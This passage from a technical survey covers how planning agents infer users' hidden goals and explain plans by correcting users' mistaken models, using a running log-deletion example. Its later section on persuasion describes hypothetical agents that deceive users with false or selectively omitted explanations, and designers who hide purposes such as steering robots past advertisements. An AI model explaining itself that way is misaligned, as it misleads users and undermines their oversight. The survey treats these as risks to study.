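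Let Gᴴ be the stated goal and G* the full goal. The stated goal is misaligned if the agent can execute some sequence of actions that ends in a state containing all of Gᴴ but not all of G*. In the disk-cleaning task, delete_logs alone is such a sequence, so the goal {space_free} is misaligned even if the agent chooses a plan that archives the logs. In the user's model no such sequence exists, so the same goal is sufficient.

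For the disk-cleaning task, the useful question is "Must the logs be archived?" A general question such as "Is that all you want?" would not help, because the user has not simply forgotten something. Mechergui and Sreedharan compare this to ordering a cup of tea. Nobody specifies that the tea should contain water, because nobody imagines making it any other way, but a person can still say whether they would mind tea made without water.

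### Simulating the user's plan

The agent could ask about every fluent in turn, but a realistic model has too many. Mechergui and Sreedharan reduce the number by assuming that the user also supplies a plan that would achieve the full goal if the user's model were right. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Check that the agent can achieve the stated goal at all.
2. Execute the user's plan in the user's model and record the final state. The full goal must be a subset of this state.
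3. Look for a plan in the agent's model that achieves every fluent in that state. If there is one, return it without asking anything.
4. Otherwise, ask about single fluents. Stop when the user requires something the agent cannot achieve together with the rest of the goal, or when a "no" leaves a set of fluents that the agent can achieve in full.

The agent has to bring about the intended outcome of the user's plan, but it does not have to follow the plan itself. In one example, a user asks a robot for tea and suggests that it climb a ladder to fetch the good tea leaves. The robot cannot climb, but it can try to get the same leaves another way. It has to find out whether the user cares about the leaves, the ladder or both.

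In the disk-cleaning task, the user suggests mount_archive, copy_logs, delete_logs. In the user's model, this plan ends in {mounted, archived, space_free}. The agent can reach the same state with the same three actions at a cost of 3, so it asks nothing. It never learns whether the user cared about the archive, but it has created one anyway. (This assumes that the model includes the fluent recording whether the logs still exist.)

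Now suppose the archive drive is broken and the agent cannot mount it, but the user does not know this. The agent cannot reach the expected final state, and it could ask two questions.

| Question | If the user says yes | If the user says no |
|---|---|---|
| Must the drive be mounted? | No plan exists | copy_to_bucket, delete_logs (cost 4) |
| Must the logs be archived? | The agent still has to ask about the drive | The agent still has to ask about the drive |

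The algorithm chooses between them by estimating the value of each question:

V(f) = p(f) · V(yes) + (1 − p(f)) · V(no)

p(f) is the probability that fluent f belongs to the full goal. The agent estimates it from plan costs, much as in goal recognition, by judging how well a goal containing f would explain the user's plan. V(yes) and V(no) approximate how certain the agent would be, after each answer, about whether it can achieve the full goal. Either answer about the drive would make the agent certain, so that question has a value of 1. The question about the archive has a value of only p(mounted), because the agent still wouldn't know whether the drive must be mounted. The agent therefore asks about the drive, the user says it doesn't need to be mounted, and the agent copies the logs to the bucket before deleting them.

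The algorithm is designed to minimise questions, which can increase the plan's cost. If the user did not care about the archive, the agent has used a plan with a cost of 4 when one with a cost of 1 would have been enough. A second question would have revealed that the user did not care.

Simulating the user's plan can also prevent harms that no rule describes, as long as the model includes a fluent that represents them. Suppose the bucket is open to the public, and the model has a fluent, *private*, that is true until the agent copies the logs there. The user's plan would have kept the logs private, so *private* is in the expected final state, and the agent treats it as a possible part of the goal. With the drive broken, the agent now has to ask about privacy as well as the drive and the archive. If the user insists on both the archive and privacy, the agent reports that no plan exists.

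Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on 25 problems from five planning domains. They removed one fluent from each goal and created a mistaken user by randomly deleting preconditions and delete effects from the true model. The agent needed no questions in 13 problems, but the other 12 often required many. In one problem about planetary rovers, the agent asked an average of 29 of the 55 possible questions. In Blocksworld, it asked about 90% of the possible questions. One likely reason is that a missing delete effect can make the user expect an impossible arrangement, such as a block that is both in the robot's hand and on a tower.

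Whether the agent needs to ask questions depends on the kind of mistake the user makes. If the user's only error is to believe in an extra precondition, as in the original disk-cleaning example, the agent can always execute the user's plan with the same result and never has to ask. Questions become necessary when the user overestimates the agent, as all the test users did. In the test, however, the missing part of the goal was chosen at random, independently of the user's false beliefs. A program also answered every question correctly, so the test does not show how well people would cope with 29 questions.

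### Language models that ask about hidden goals

Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, tested whether language models can find the missing goals themselves, using 500 generated problems in five domains. In each problem, the user wrongly believed that two to four additional facts were true at the start. The full goal usually had four or five fluents, and the agent received about two of them. The language model received the user's model, the agent's model and the user's plan, and had to name the full goal. An answer counted as correct only if it contained every fluent of the goal and no others.

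In the first experiment, all the models answered without asking a question. This is weak evidence that they would not ask in practice, because the prompt requested a final answer and gave no opportunity for a reply to a question. In the second experiment, the researchers told each model to write questions. A version of DeepSeek-R1, another language model, played the user and answered them, and the model that had asked the questions then named the goal. The table compares the two experiments for the two models that completed most of the problems. The wording was the same in both experiments apart from the added answers.

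| Domain | Gemma-4-26B, fully correct | Gemma, answers with wrong extra goals | Qwen3.5-27B, fully correct | Qwen, answers with wrong extra goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 13% → 42% | 19% → 38% | 19% → 27% | 25% → 38% |
| Childsnack | 20% → 18% | 19% → 39% | 24% → 13% | 12% → 51% |
| Driverlog | 31% → 32% | 7% → 23% | 39% → 31% | 7% → 41% |
| Rovers | 22% → 21% | 22% → 44% | 52% → 37% | 5% → 34% |
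| Satellite | 4% → 8% | 17% → 21% | 12% → 11% | 5% → 19% |

Asking questions helped Gemma greatly in Blocksworld and hardly at all elsewhere, while Qwen did worse in four of the five domains. Wrong extra goals became more common in every domain. They probably explain most of Qwen's decline in Rovers, where it still found 70% of the hidden goals, compared with 75% before. With a second wording of the prompt, asking questions improved Gemma's results in all five domains and Qwen's in three. About a third of the Rovers problems did not finish within the time limit, so the figures for that domain are less certain.

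The simulated user makes these results hard to apply to people. It had the complete list of goals and often recited it, so the language model only had to copy the answer. A real user who considers archiving inevitable would not mention it, which is why Mechergui and Sreedharan expect direct questions about the goal to fail. At other times the simulated user wrongly said that the goals in the agent's file were complete, which would lead the agent to stop looking for more. Sikes and Sreedharan did not measure how often either happened, so the improvement in Blocksworld may have come from good questions or from the simulated user reciting the goals.

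The scoring also required more precision than an agent needs. The planning algorithm doesn't have to identify the exact goal, although it may if it asks about every fluent. It stops as soon as it has a plan that covers everything the user might still want. In the disk-cleaning task, it archives the logs without establishing whether the user cares about them. The test would usually count an answer as wrong if it treated the whole expected outcome as the goal. An extra goal is fairly harmless if the user's plan would have achieved it anyway, but more worrying if the language model invented it. The study does not distinguish these cases or compare the language model with the planning algorithm on the same problems.

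### From goals to rewards

Many agents maximise a reward instead of reaching a goal. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) extends the approach to these agents, including those whose actions have uncertain outcomes. The agent has a policy, which gives an action for each state, instead of a plan. The user has expectations about which states the agent will visit and how often. For example, ⟨{s}, =, 0⟩ means that the agent should never visit state s, and ⟨{s}, >, 0⟩ means that it should visit s at some point.

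The user considers a reward function sufficient if, in the user's model, every policy they think the agent might choose would meet their expectations. The reward is misspecified if at least one policy that is optimal in the agent's model violates an expectation in that model. A user can therefore write a reward that is correct for the world as they imagine it but misspecified for the real world.

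Mechergui and Sreedharan illustrate this with two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe state. The user has mistaken each switch for the other, so any reward that looks right to the user makes the agent press the wrong one. They conclude that there may be no single "true" reward for an agent to recover. This would undermine methods such as inverse reward design, which treats the written reward as a clue to a true reward that holds in every environment.

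However, the example depends on a technical choice. In their definition, rewards attach to actions, and the agent takes no action after reaching an end state, so the user can reward the agent only for pressing a switch. If the user could reward the safe state itself, the same reward would be correct in both models. The argument is therefore strongest against rewards that encode how the agent should reach its goal. Mechergui and Sreedharan note that people often write such rewards.

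Their algorithm needs the user's reward function and the user's model, but no plan. It finds the policies that are optimal in the user's model. States that none of these policies visit may be forbidden, and states that all of them visit may be part of what the user wants. The agent then looks for a policy in its own model that avoids all the possibly forbidden states and visits all the possibly wanted ones. If there is none, it asks the user about the states that prevent such a policy, for example "Do I need to avoid this state?"

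In the user's model of the disk-cleaning task, the agent can never reach a state where space is free but the logs are not archived. The algorithm therefore treats that state as possibly forbidden, which rules out running delete_logs immediately. The plan that mounts the drive and copies the logs before deleting them passes only through states the user expects, so the agent can choose it without asking.

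In tests on grid worlds with 9 to 144 squares, the agent asked between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average and violated none of the user's expectations. A version of inverse reward design, which could not ask questions, averaged between 0.9 and 6 violations. The researchers had simplified this method by removing its inference over possible rewards, so the comparison is a poor guide to how the original would perform. The agent also had an accurate copy of the user's model and received truthful answers.

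### Changing the environment

A designer can sometimes prevent the mismatch before anyone gives an instruction. *Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design* (Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan, 2024) describes a robot told to water plants under heat lamps. The user expects it to use a watering can and does not know that it can use a hose. The robot sprays the lamps with the hose, they shatter, and the greenhouse catches fire. The designer could have prevented this by removing the hose beforehand, without asking the user anything.

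Goal state divergence measures the mismatch as the set of fluents on which the expected and actual final states differ. In the disk-cleaning task, the user expects {mounted, archived, space_free} and the agent's cheapest plan produces {space_free}, so the divergence is {mounted, archived}. If an administrator arranges for the server to archive its logs every night, archived is true at the start in both models. The cheapest plan in each is then delete_logs alone, and the final states are identical, so the user's false belief about delete_logs no longer does any harm.

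The designer may not know which plan the user has in mind, so Sikes and colleagues calculate the smallest and largest possible divergence over all plans in the two models. They combine both models into one task for an ordinary planner, which completes a plan in the user's model, then one in the agent's model, and compares the results fluent by fluent. Penalizing each agreement makes the planner find the pair of plans that differ most, while penalizing each disagreement gives the pair that differ least. Their algorithm then searches for the smallest set of changes to the initial state that allows complete agreement and keeps the largest divergence below a chosen limit. Its average run time was at most about two minutes per problem.

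The largest divergence can mislead because it includes plans nobody would choose. With nightly archiving, the divergence is still 1, since one plan might mount the drive for no reason while the other does not. In the greenhouse, moving the hose further away does not reduce it, because some plan still fetches the hose. A designer who relies on this figure may change more than necessary.

Designing the environment also gives the designer power. *Who Am I Dealing With?* (Caglar, Sreedharan and Vered, 2025) gives the example of a designer who places obstacles so that a robot's best route leads its operator past advertisements.

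### Comparison with assistance games

The best-known formal approach to hidden objectives is the assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes it as a game in which a person and an assistant share a reward function that the assistant is initially uncertain about. The assistant learns about the reward from the person's behaviour and chooses its own actions to maximise it. In that study's test environment, an AI helps a person build a structure in the video game Minecraft without knowing in advance what the person wants.

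In an assistance game, an agent can weigh the burden of asking a question against the harm of a mistake. Suppose the maintenance agent believes there is a 10% chance that the user wants the logs archived. The penalty is 100 for losing wanted logs, 2 for archiving them, and 1 for interrupting the user. Deleting at once has an expected penalty of 10, and archiving without asking has a penalty of 2. The agent should ask first, because it then archives the logs only if the user says yes, which lowers the expected penalty to 1.2.

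This result depends on how the agent interprets the user's silence about the archive. If it assumes the user knows that delete_logs works on unarchived logs, it will take the silence as evidence that the user does not want an archive. Its estimate of the probability that the user wants one might fall from 10% to 0.5%. Deleting at once then has an expected cost of only 0.5, so the agent destroys the logs without asking. Mechergui and Sreedharan criticize assistance games for not explicitly representing users' false beliefs about the agent. However, solving an assistance game from the agent's side already requires the designer to specify how a user with a given intent would behave, and this specification could include those beliefs.

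Both approaches therefore need a good model of the user. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), which adapts assistance games to language-model assistants, makes its tests more realistic by giving the assistant a user model that differs from the simulated user. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, note that assistance games are also generally intractable to solve exactly, though they identify a class of games in which the person's first action can reveal the goal.

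### When the user's model is uncertain

Goal alignment, expectation alignment and environment design all assume that someone can write down the user's model. Sikes and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable in structured settings. For example, someone who has worked with an earlier version of a robot will probably expect the new one to have the same abilities. They add that a designer can learn a user's model from data, reuse it for many tasks, and sometimes apply it to a group of people.

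The consequences of misjudging what the user believes depend on the mistake. Suppose the agent assumes that the user knows delete_logs needs no preparation. If the user supplies the three-step plan, this error does no harm, because the plan ends in the same state in either model. But an agent that has only a reward function would conclude that the user expects it to delete the logs at once.

Mistakes about effects can cause harm even when the user supplies a plan. Suppose the user thinks that delete_logs moves the logs to the archive, and suggests delete_logs alone. In the user's model, this plan ends in {space_free, archived}. An agent that wrongly assumes the user shares its model computes the outcome as {space_free}, finds that it can achieve this, and deletes the logs. It does so without asking the user, because under the algorithm it asks questions only when it cannot achieve the computed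 outcome. The guarantee that the plan will satisfy the user therefore depends on how accurately the agent models the user's beliefs.

One solution is to consider several possible user models. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2026) looks for states that the user would consider unavoidable. In the paper's example, a tourist asks for directions to a museum. They also want to see the city centre, but do not mention it because they expect to walk through it on any route. The agent plans to use the metro, which the tourist does not know about, and would skip the centre.

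Tulli and colleagues collect these unavoidable states from all the user models they consider possible and treat each one as a potential subgoal. The agent first asks about the states it cannot reach, and Tulli and colleagues prove that this order minimises the expected number of questions. In the disk-cleaning task, the potential subgoal is to have the logs archived, because every plan in the user's model archives them before deleting them. An agent that is unsure whether the user holds the false belief could archive the logs anyway, which raises the plan cost from 1 to 3. Considering more user models makes it more likely that the right one is among them, but it also adds potential subgoals the user may not care about, which lead to unnecessary work or questions.

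Language models could help by inferring the user's beliefs from the conversation. Ruan and colleagues tested this on 390 scenarios in which a request rests on a false belief. Models prompted to infer the user's beliefs and background before proposing a solution usually gave better solutions, with an average gain of 13 points for GPT-5.6-Sol and almost 12 for Qwen3.8-27B. Language models wrote the scenarios and scored the solutions, though the scores agreed with those of human experts in 83% of sampled cases.

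An agent can infer what a user believes without accepting it as true. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) reports that a user's plausible but wrong explanation of a bug often misleads coding agents. An agent has to check such an explanation against the code, just as the maintenance agent has to check the user's belief about delete_logs against what the command does.

A language model usually describes the user's beliefs in a sentence, but planning algorithms need a model they can execute. A simple mistake, such as "The user thinks logs must be archived before deletion", can be translated into one extra precondition on delete_logs. A planner could then compute what the user expects and whether the agent can deliver it. Sikes and Sreedharan gave their language models both planning models ready-made, and Ruan and colleagues used no planning models, so neither study tested this approach.

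## Explaining a plan by correcting the user's model

An agent that knows what its user wrongly believes can also tell the user. In model reconciliation, the agent looks for the smallest set of corrections to the user's model that makes the agent's plan optimal in the corrected model.

Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2021), in *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, start from a plan π that is optimal in the agent's model. An explanation is a set of changes E to the user's model Mᵁ, which produces a corrected model M̂ = Mᵁ + E. The explanation is complete if

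C(π, M̂) = C\*(M̂).

Here C(π, M̂) is the cost of the plan π in the corrected model M̂, which is infinite if the plan fails there, and C\*(M̂) is the cost of an optimal plan in M̂. Every change must also agree with the agent's model, so the agent cannot tell the user anything that contradicts that model.

In the disk-cleaning task with the stated goal {space_free}, the user's model wrongly includes archived as a precondition of delete_logs, so the agent's plan, delete_logs, has infinite cost in that model. Once that precondition is removed, no plan has a lower cost than delete_logs. The complete explanation is "delete_logs does not require the logs to be archived."

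The agent has now explained its plan under the formal definition. But the user may realise that the instruction permits the agent to destroy the only copy, and may add the condition "archived" to the goal. The algorithm does not search for this change to the goal. The change depends on the user hearing the explanation before the deletion and thinking through what it implies.

The agent could also avoid having to explain its plan by doing what the user expects. Chakraborti and colleagues call this explicable planning. The agent chooses a plan that looks right in the user's model, even though it is suboptimal in its own. Here it would choose the three-step plan, which would save the logs even if the user never learned of their mistake.

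### Searching through possible models

The search treats a model as a list of statements, such as "archived is a precondition of delete_logs" or "mount_archive costs 1". Each step adds, removes or corrects one statement. If the two models differ in n places, there are 2ⁿ combinations of corrections.

Suppose the user makes two further mistakes: they think that mounting the drive costs 5, and they do not know that the agent can copy to the bucket. The search for an explanation of delete_logs then goes as follows:

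1. Start with the user's uncorrected model. The cheapest plan there is mount_archive, copy_logs, delete_logs, at a cost of 7. The agent's plan fails, so the user needs an explanation.
2. Generate every model that is one correction away. There are three, one for each mistake.
3. Order them. Models with fewer corrections come first. Among equals, the algorithm prefers corrections about actions in the agent's plan or in the plan the user expects, so the bucket comes last.
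4. Run an optimal planner on each model in turn. Correcting the mounting cost does not help, because delete_logs still fails. Removing the false precondition makes delete_logs optimal, and the search stops.

The algorithm tries smaller sets of corrections first, going on to pairs only if no single correction works. It therefore finds a minimally complete explanation, meaning that no smaller set of corrections would be complete. Here one correction is enough, so the user hears about only one of their three mistakes.

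Two simpler methods avoid the search. The agent could list every difference between the models, which is always complete but can be long. It could also list only the differences that concern actions in its plan, but this may leave the plan unexplained. Suppose the goal includes the archive and the user's only mistake is to think that copying to the bucket costs 1. The user would expect a plan that costs 2, but the agent's three-step plan costs 3. The user is right about all three of the agent's actions, so the second method gives no explanation.

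Model reconciliation can also explain why there is no plan. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) applies it to unsolvable tasks that involve continuous quantities, such as the water level in a tank. The agent corrects the beliefs that make the user think a solution exists.

### Explanations that remain valid

A complete explanation can stop working when the user learns something else. Suppose the user states the full goal, {space_free, archived}, and now knows how delete_logs works. They still think mounting costs 5 and do not know about the bucket. The agent plans mount_archive, copy_logs, delete_logs.

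| What the user has learned | Cost of the agent's plan in the user's model | Cheapest plan with the bucket | Does the agent's plan look optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 | unknown to the user | yes |
| The bucket exists | 7 | 4 | no |
| Mounting costs 1 | 3 | unknown to the user | yes |
| Both | 3 | 4 | yes |

At first the user needs no explanation, because they know of no other way to archive the logs, even though they overestimate the cost of the plan. If a colleague then mentions the bucket, the user will think the agent wasted 3 units.

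An explanation is monotonic if it remains complete no matter which of the remaining differences the user learns about later. In this example, a monotonic explanation must include the true cost of mounting but can leave out the bucket.

To find the smallest monotonic explanation, the algorithm starts from the agent's model and undoes corrections. The plan stays optimal if the algorithm removes the bucket, but not if it restores the false mounting cost. The algorithm therefore rejects every model that contains this mistake, including the user's original model, even though the plan looks optimal there. So the agent can safely leave out only the correction about the bucket.

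A monotonic explanation can differ completely from the shortest one. Sreedharan and colleagues give the example of a robot called Fetch, which must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves. One action, tuck, does both. A user who knows none of this wonders why the robot tucks in its arm. The shortest explanation is that moving requires a tucked arm. But if the user later learns that moving also requires a lowered torso, they will think the robot has forgotten a step. The smallest monotonic explanation is that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking lowers it, with no mention of the tucked arm.

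### How long the search takes

The search is slow because testing a model means solving a planning problem optimally. In four planetary rover tests by Sreedharan and colleagues, the models differed in ten places, but one or two corrections were enough. Finding them took 13 to 105 seconds, while finding the smallest monotonic explanation took 34 to 63 minutes. In two of four Blocksworld problems, the search for the shortest explanation took about 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten.

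The agent must search for corrections that make its plan optimal in the user's model, and checking each candidate set requires a second search through alternative plans. For simple planning models, deciding whether an explanation of a given size exists is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that researchers believe is harder than NP.

*Compiling Model Reconciliation Explanation Problems into Stackelberg and FOND Planning Problems* (Sreedharan and Bercher, 2026) translates the whole task into a form existing planners can solve. In the Stackelberg version, a leader chooses the corrections and executes the agent's plan. A follower then tries to show that the plan failed or to find a shorter one. If the follower can do neither, the corrections are a complete explanation. The other version uses fully observable non-deterministic (FOND) planning, in which an action can have several outcomes. The outcomes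 represent all the shorter plans the user might think of, and the planner must find corrections that rule out every one.

The researchers created 100 test problems by changing five initial facts in the user's model, and gave each method 30 minutes per problem. They compared the new methods with breadth-first search, which tries all small sets of corrections in turn, and with an earlier algorithm based on hitting sets. The table gives the range of average times across five planning tasks per domain, with the number of problems solved out of 25 in brackets.

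| Domain | Stackelberg | FOND | Breadth-first search | Hitting sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 1.5–6.6 s (25) | 56–771 s (10) | 9.3–16.2 s (25) | 1.4–3.4 s (25) |
| Driverlog | 4.1–19.5 s (25) | 6.8 s (3) | 3.2–50.4 s (25) | 5.3–454.7 s (25) |
| Rovers | 0.9–29.6 s (25) | – (0) | 2.1–18.8 s (25) | 10.3–51.8 s (15) |
| Zenotravel | 0.2–327.6 s (25) | 0.2 s (5) | 5.3–50.5 s (25) | 129.5 s (5) |

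The Stackelberg version was faster than breadth-first search on half of the 20 planning tasks, but much slower on the largest ones. Breadth-first search probably did well because the explanations were short, averaging one to four corrections. The Stackelberg version may have a clearer advantage when users need more corrections.

### When the agent is unsure what the user believes

Suppose the agent does not know whether the user believes that delete_logs requires an archive. With k such uncertainties, there are 2ᵏ possible user models. Sreedharan and colleagues look for a single explanation that works in all of them.

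The method tracks only two extreme models instead of testing every possible one. The easiest model contains none of the uncertain preconditions and all of the uncertain helpful effects, and the hardest model is the reverse. If the plan is optimal in the easiest model, no possible model allows a better one. If it also works in the hardest model, it works in all of them. With 16 possible models, this took 292 seconds, while searching each model separately took 936 seconds.

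An explanation that covers every possibility may tell users things they already know. The agent can first ask, "Do you think the logs must be archived before deletion?" If the user says no, the agent has nothing to explain. A faster variant searches for any explanation that would work under some guess about the user, then asks whether the guess is right. It found its first explanation within 30 seconds in all 30 test problems, while the other methods sometimes needed almost 30 minutes. However, it often requires a longer exchange with the user.

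*Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (Vasileiou, Kumar et al., 2023) presents an approach that works without a user's model. The user asks about a decision, the agent gives an argument for it, and either can reply with a counterargument. In the disk-cleaning task, the user might object that the logs must be archived first, which reveals the false belief, and the agent would reply that the command has no such requirement. The dialogue ends when the user says they understand, even if they still disagree. After simulations and a study with people, the researchers call the approach promising.

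### Tests with people

Sreedharan and colleagues report two studies set in a building damaged by a disaster. A robot inside knows where rubble blocks the way, while its commander outside has an outdated map.

In one study, 22 people played the robot, and each explained 12 routes by marking corrections on the commander's map. The 12 who could mark as much as they liked mostly marked every difference, while the 10 who had to use as little information as possible mostly gave minimally complete explanations. Most agreed that the corrections were necessary, but they were less sure that corrections were enough, and some added comparisons with the cost of other routes. Because the researchers told participants to mark up the map, the study does not show that people would explain a plan this way unprompted.

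In the other study, 27 people played the commander and judged whether each of 12 routes was optimal or merely possible. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. Most of those who asked for an explanation then judged the route correctly, and most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown. The accuracy results leave out people who did not ask, so they do not show how much the explanations improved anyone's judgement.

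The participants did not plan optimally, although the theory assumes that users do. They asked for an explanation about a third of the time when the route was optimal on their own map, and failed to ask about 40% of the time when it was not. An agent that waits for the user to object may therefore never get to correct a false belief.

Users may also want to know how to get a different result. *Investigating the Applications of Model Reasoning for Human-Aware AI Systems* (Caglar, 2025) combines corrections to the user's model with changes to the situation that would make the user's expected plan optimal. In a study, 90 participants received an explanation, a list of such changes, or both. Their ratings differed significantly only on how clear the answer was and how well they could act on it.

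### Language models and the choice of corrections

Often several explanations are equally short, and the search has no criterion for choosing among them. Sreedharan and colleagues cite an earlier study in which participants favoured explanations about the effects of actions. A language model might be able to predict which correction a user would find most natural.

Caglar, Belhaj and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Fix Issues with Reasoning Models?*, tested a related ability. They deleted one to four initial facts from planning tasks in five domains and asked a language model to suggest changes that would make an unsolvable task solvable or an invalid plan valid. A suggestion was sound if it achieved this, and reasonable if it was also a change someone could plausibly make. For example, starting a bus service was reasonable between neighbouring cities but not between distant ones.

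The table compares three ways of using GPT-4. The figures are totals across the five domains.

| Method | Unsolvable tasks (564): sound | Of these, reasonable | Invalid plans (563): sound | Of these, reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 399 | 136 | 493 | 264 |
| Search finds candidates, language model chooses | 464 | 81 | 258 | 164 |
| Language model ranks changes, search combines them | 270 | 56 | 375 | 278 |

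Caglar and colleagues conclude that the language model alone did better than either combination. This holds for reasonable changes to unsolvable tasks but is less clear otherwise. For the method in which the language model chooses among candidates, the paper's overall totals (198 and 170 sound solutions) are lower than the sums of its domain figures. The table uses the sums, and by those, search found more sound solutions to the unsolvable tasks than GPT-4 did. Search failed mainly because it ran out of time or memory, and GPT-4 is a model from 2023, so the results for both could be different today.

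The experiment repaired planning tasks and did not explain anything to users. Explanation is easier in one respect, because the only permitted corrections are the differences between two files. A program can reject any other correction, and a planner can check whether the remaining ones are enough to explain the plan. The language model would only have to choose among true and complete explanations, so its mistakes could make an explanation less helpful but not false.

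### Correcting both sides

The agent's model can also be wrong. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge this, but their method changes only the user's model, so an agent with a false belief would pass it on to the user.

*Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (Moorman, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a dialogue in which the robot and the user can each learn from the other. It starts when the user interrupts or when the robot sees the user do something unexpected. A language model works out which fact is missing and who lacks it. If the robot lacks it, another language model updates the robot's PDDL file. If the user lacks it, the robot states the fact and asks the user to repeat it. The paper describes a planned experiment in which a person and a robot prepare a dinner party, but it reports no results.

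Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, built a working system for a robot arm on a wheelchair. The user asks why the robot cannot do something, such as pick up a cup. A language model compares the question with the robot's records in four steps:

1. Does the robot know this kind of object?
2. Is the action in fact possible now?
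3. Has the robot located the object in the scene?
4. Does an unmet precondition block the action?

The answer serves as the explanation. If the robot says that the microwave is closed and the user replies that it is open, the system changes the robot's record. When the robot has missed an object, the system can suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view.

The researchers tested the system on 40 recorded situations, running each three times. It explained missing objects correctly in 100% of runs and unmet preconditions in 79%, and its suggestions for recovering from missing objects were right in 78%. Many errors came from unusual names. The robot's database listed a kitchen cabinet under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes mistook for a bag. Adding a short dictionary of such names raised accuracy on preconditions to 92%. The same language model did considerably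 worse when given only the camera image and not the robot's records. The researchers have not yet tested the system with users.

A system that accepts corrections from users can accept false ones, such as a claim that the archive drive is attached when it is not, so it should check each correction when it can.

### When the agent has no written model

Both of these robots have an explicit model in PDDL, and the language model handles the conversation. A language agent has no such explicit model, so to explain its plan by model reconciliation, someone has to write a stand-in, perhaps by translating the tool descriptions into PDDL. The method then reconciles the user's model with the stand-in, which may not match the beliefs the agent acted on.

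The result can still be useful. If the stand-in describes the server correctly, delete_logs does not require an archive, and the user can repair the goal regardless of what happened inside the network.

However, the same explanation may be wrong about the agent's reasons. Suppose the agent deleted the logs because it wrongly assumed that a nightly job had archived them. The user hears only that deletion requires no archive and concludes that the agent will make a copy if asked. Next time, the user asks for a copy, but the agent still believes one exists and deletes the logs at once. The explanation was true of the server but misled the user about what the agent would do.

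An error in the stand-in can do more direct harm. Suppose it falsely lists the logs as archived at the start. It then differs from the user's model in two places, and either correction alone makes delete_logs look optimal. The search may therefore select the false correction, and the user, told that the logs are already archived, would lose their reason to intervene.

The method also assumes that the agent's plan is optimal in its own model, which may not hold for a language agent. Suppose the agent copies the logs to the bucket and deletes them, at a cost of 4, although using the drive would cost 3. Even a user who knows everything about the server would prefer the drive, so no set of true corrections can make this plan optimal. This failure shows that the stand-in does not account for the agent's choice. If a designer instead raised the mounting cost in the stand-in to 3, the method would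 produce a complete explanation, but with an invented reason.

### Persuading instead of informing

Model reconciliation succeeds when the user can no longer think of a better plan. A system that aims for this could lead users to accept a bad plan.

The main protection against dishonest explanations is the rule that corrections must agree with the agent's model. Chakraborti and colleagues warn that without it, a planner could deceive people. *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (2018) asked study participants to imagine a rescue worker who takes a detour because rubble blocks the direct route in several places. An honest explanation has to mention every blockage, but the false claim that a single door is blocked would be shorter and explain the detour just as well.

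An explanation can also mislead when every statement in it is true. Suppose the archive drive is broken and the bucket is open to the public. The user doesn't know that the drive is broken or that the bucket exists. For the goal {space_free, archived}, the agent plans copy_to_bucket, then delete_logs. The shortest complete explanation is that the drive is broken and that the agent can copy to a bucket. Both this explanation and a monotonic one omit that anyone can read the bucket, because privacy is not part of the stated goal and so does not affect whether the plan is optimal. The user may well approve the plan when they would have objected if they had known the bucket was public.

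Asking questions first can have a similar effect. Sreedharan and colleagues note that an agent that finds out what the user does not know so that it can explain less could be accused of lying by omission. Explanations can also hide other people's purposes. If a designer steers a robot past advertisements, the robot can truthfully say that the direct route is blocked without mentioning the designer's purpose. Caglar therefore extends explanations to include the designer's intentions.

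Some evidence suggests that people do not accept a plan just because it comes with an explanation. In the study with 27 commanders, some explanations showed that a route was possible but not that it was optimal, and participants generally recognised this. However, the robot never lied or proposed an impossible route, and no route had a hidden harm. The study therefore does not show whether participants would have noticed a misleading explanation, and their increased trust could make them less likely to check one.

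The agent can reduce the risk by choosing what to say based on the consequences for the user as well as the length of the explanation. In the example with the public bucket, it could compare the outcome the user expects with the outcome of its own plan and report every difference. The user would then learn that the drive will not be mounted, which they probably do not mind. If the model has a fluent for privacy, they would also learn that the logs will no longer be private.

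## Answering why and why-not questions about a plan

Model reconciliation requires the agent to know, at least roughly, what the user believes. If it does not, the user can ask about the plan, for example, "Why don't you copy the logs first?" A question about why the agent chose its plan over an alternative the user has in mind is called a contrastive question. A planner can answer it by working out what that alternative would involve.

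### Planning again with the user's alternative

Krarup and colleagues describe a procedure with four steps:

1. Turn the question into a constraint that the user's alternative satisfies and the agent's plan does not.
2. Write the constraint into a copy of the planning model.
3. Run the planner on the copy, and check the new plan in the original model.
4. Show the user how the two plans differ.

The user can then accept one of the plans or ask another question, which adds a further constraint.

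For the stated goal {space_free}, the agent plans delete_logs at a cost of 1. The user's question becomes the constraint that copy_logs must come before delete_logs. To enforce it, a program gives copy_logs an extra effect that makes a new fluent, done_copy, true, and makes done_copy a precondition of delete_logs. Only delete_logs frees space, so every plan must now copy the logs first. The lowest-cost plan is mount_archive, copy_logs, delete_logs, with a cost of 3. The agent can answer that copying first is possible but raises the plan's cost by 2.

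Someone who sees only the costs could think the agent has found a lower-cost way to get the same result, so the agent should also report that only the longer plan leaves the logs archived.

The new precondition is almost the same as the user's false belief that delete_logs works only on archived logs. Krarup and colleagues point out that users can bring the agent's model closer to their own this way. The agent needs no model of the user, but users have to notice what is odd about a plan and ask about it.

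Small differences in a question's wording can change the constraint it produces. If the user leaves out "first" and asks "Why don't you copy the logs?", the constraint only requires copy_logs to appear somewhere in the plan. Without the fluent that records whether the logs still exist, the planner could then delete the logs before copying them.

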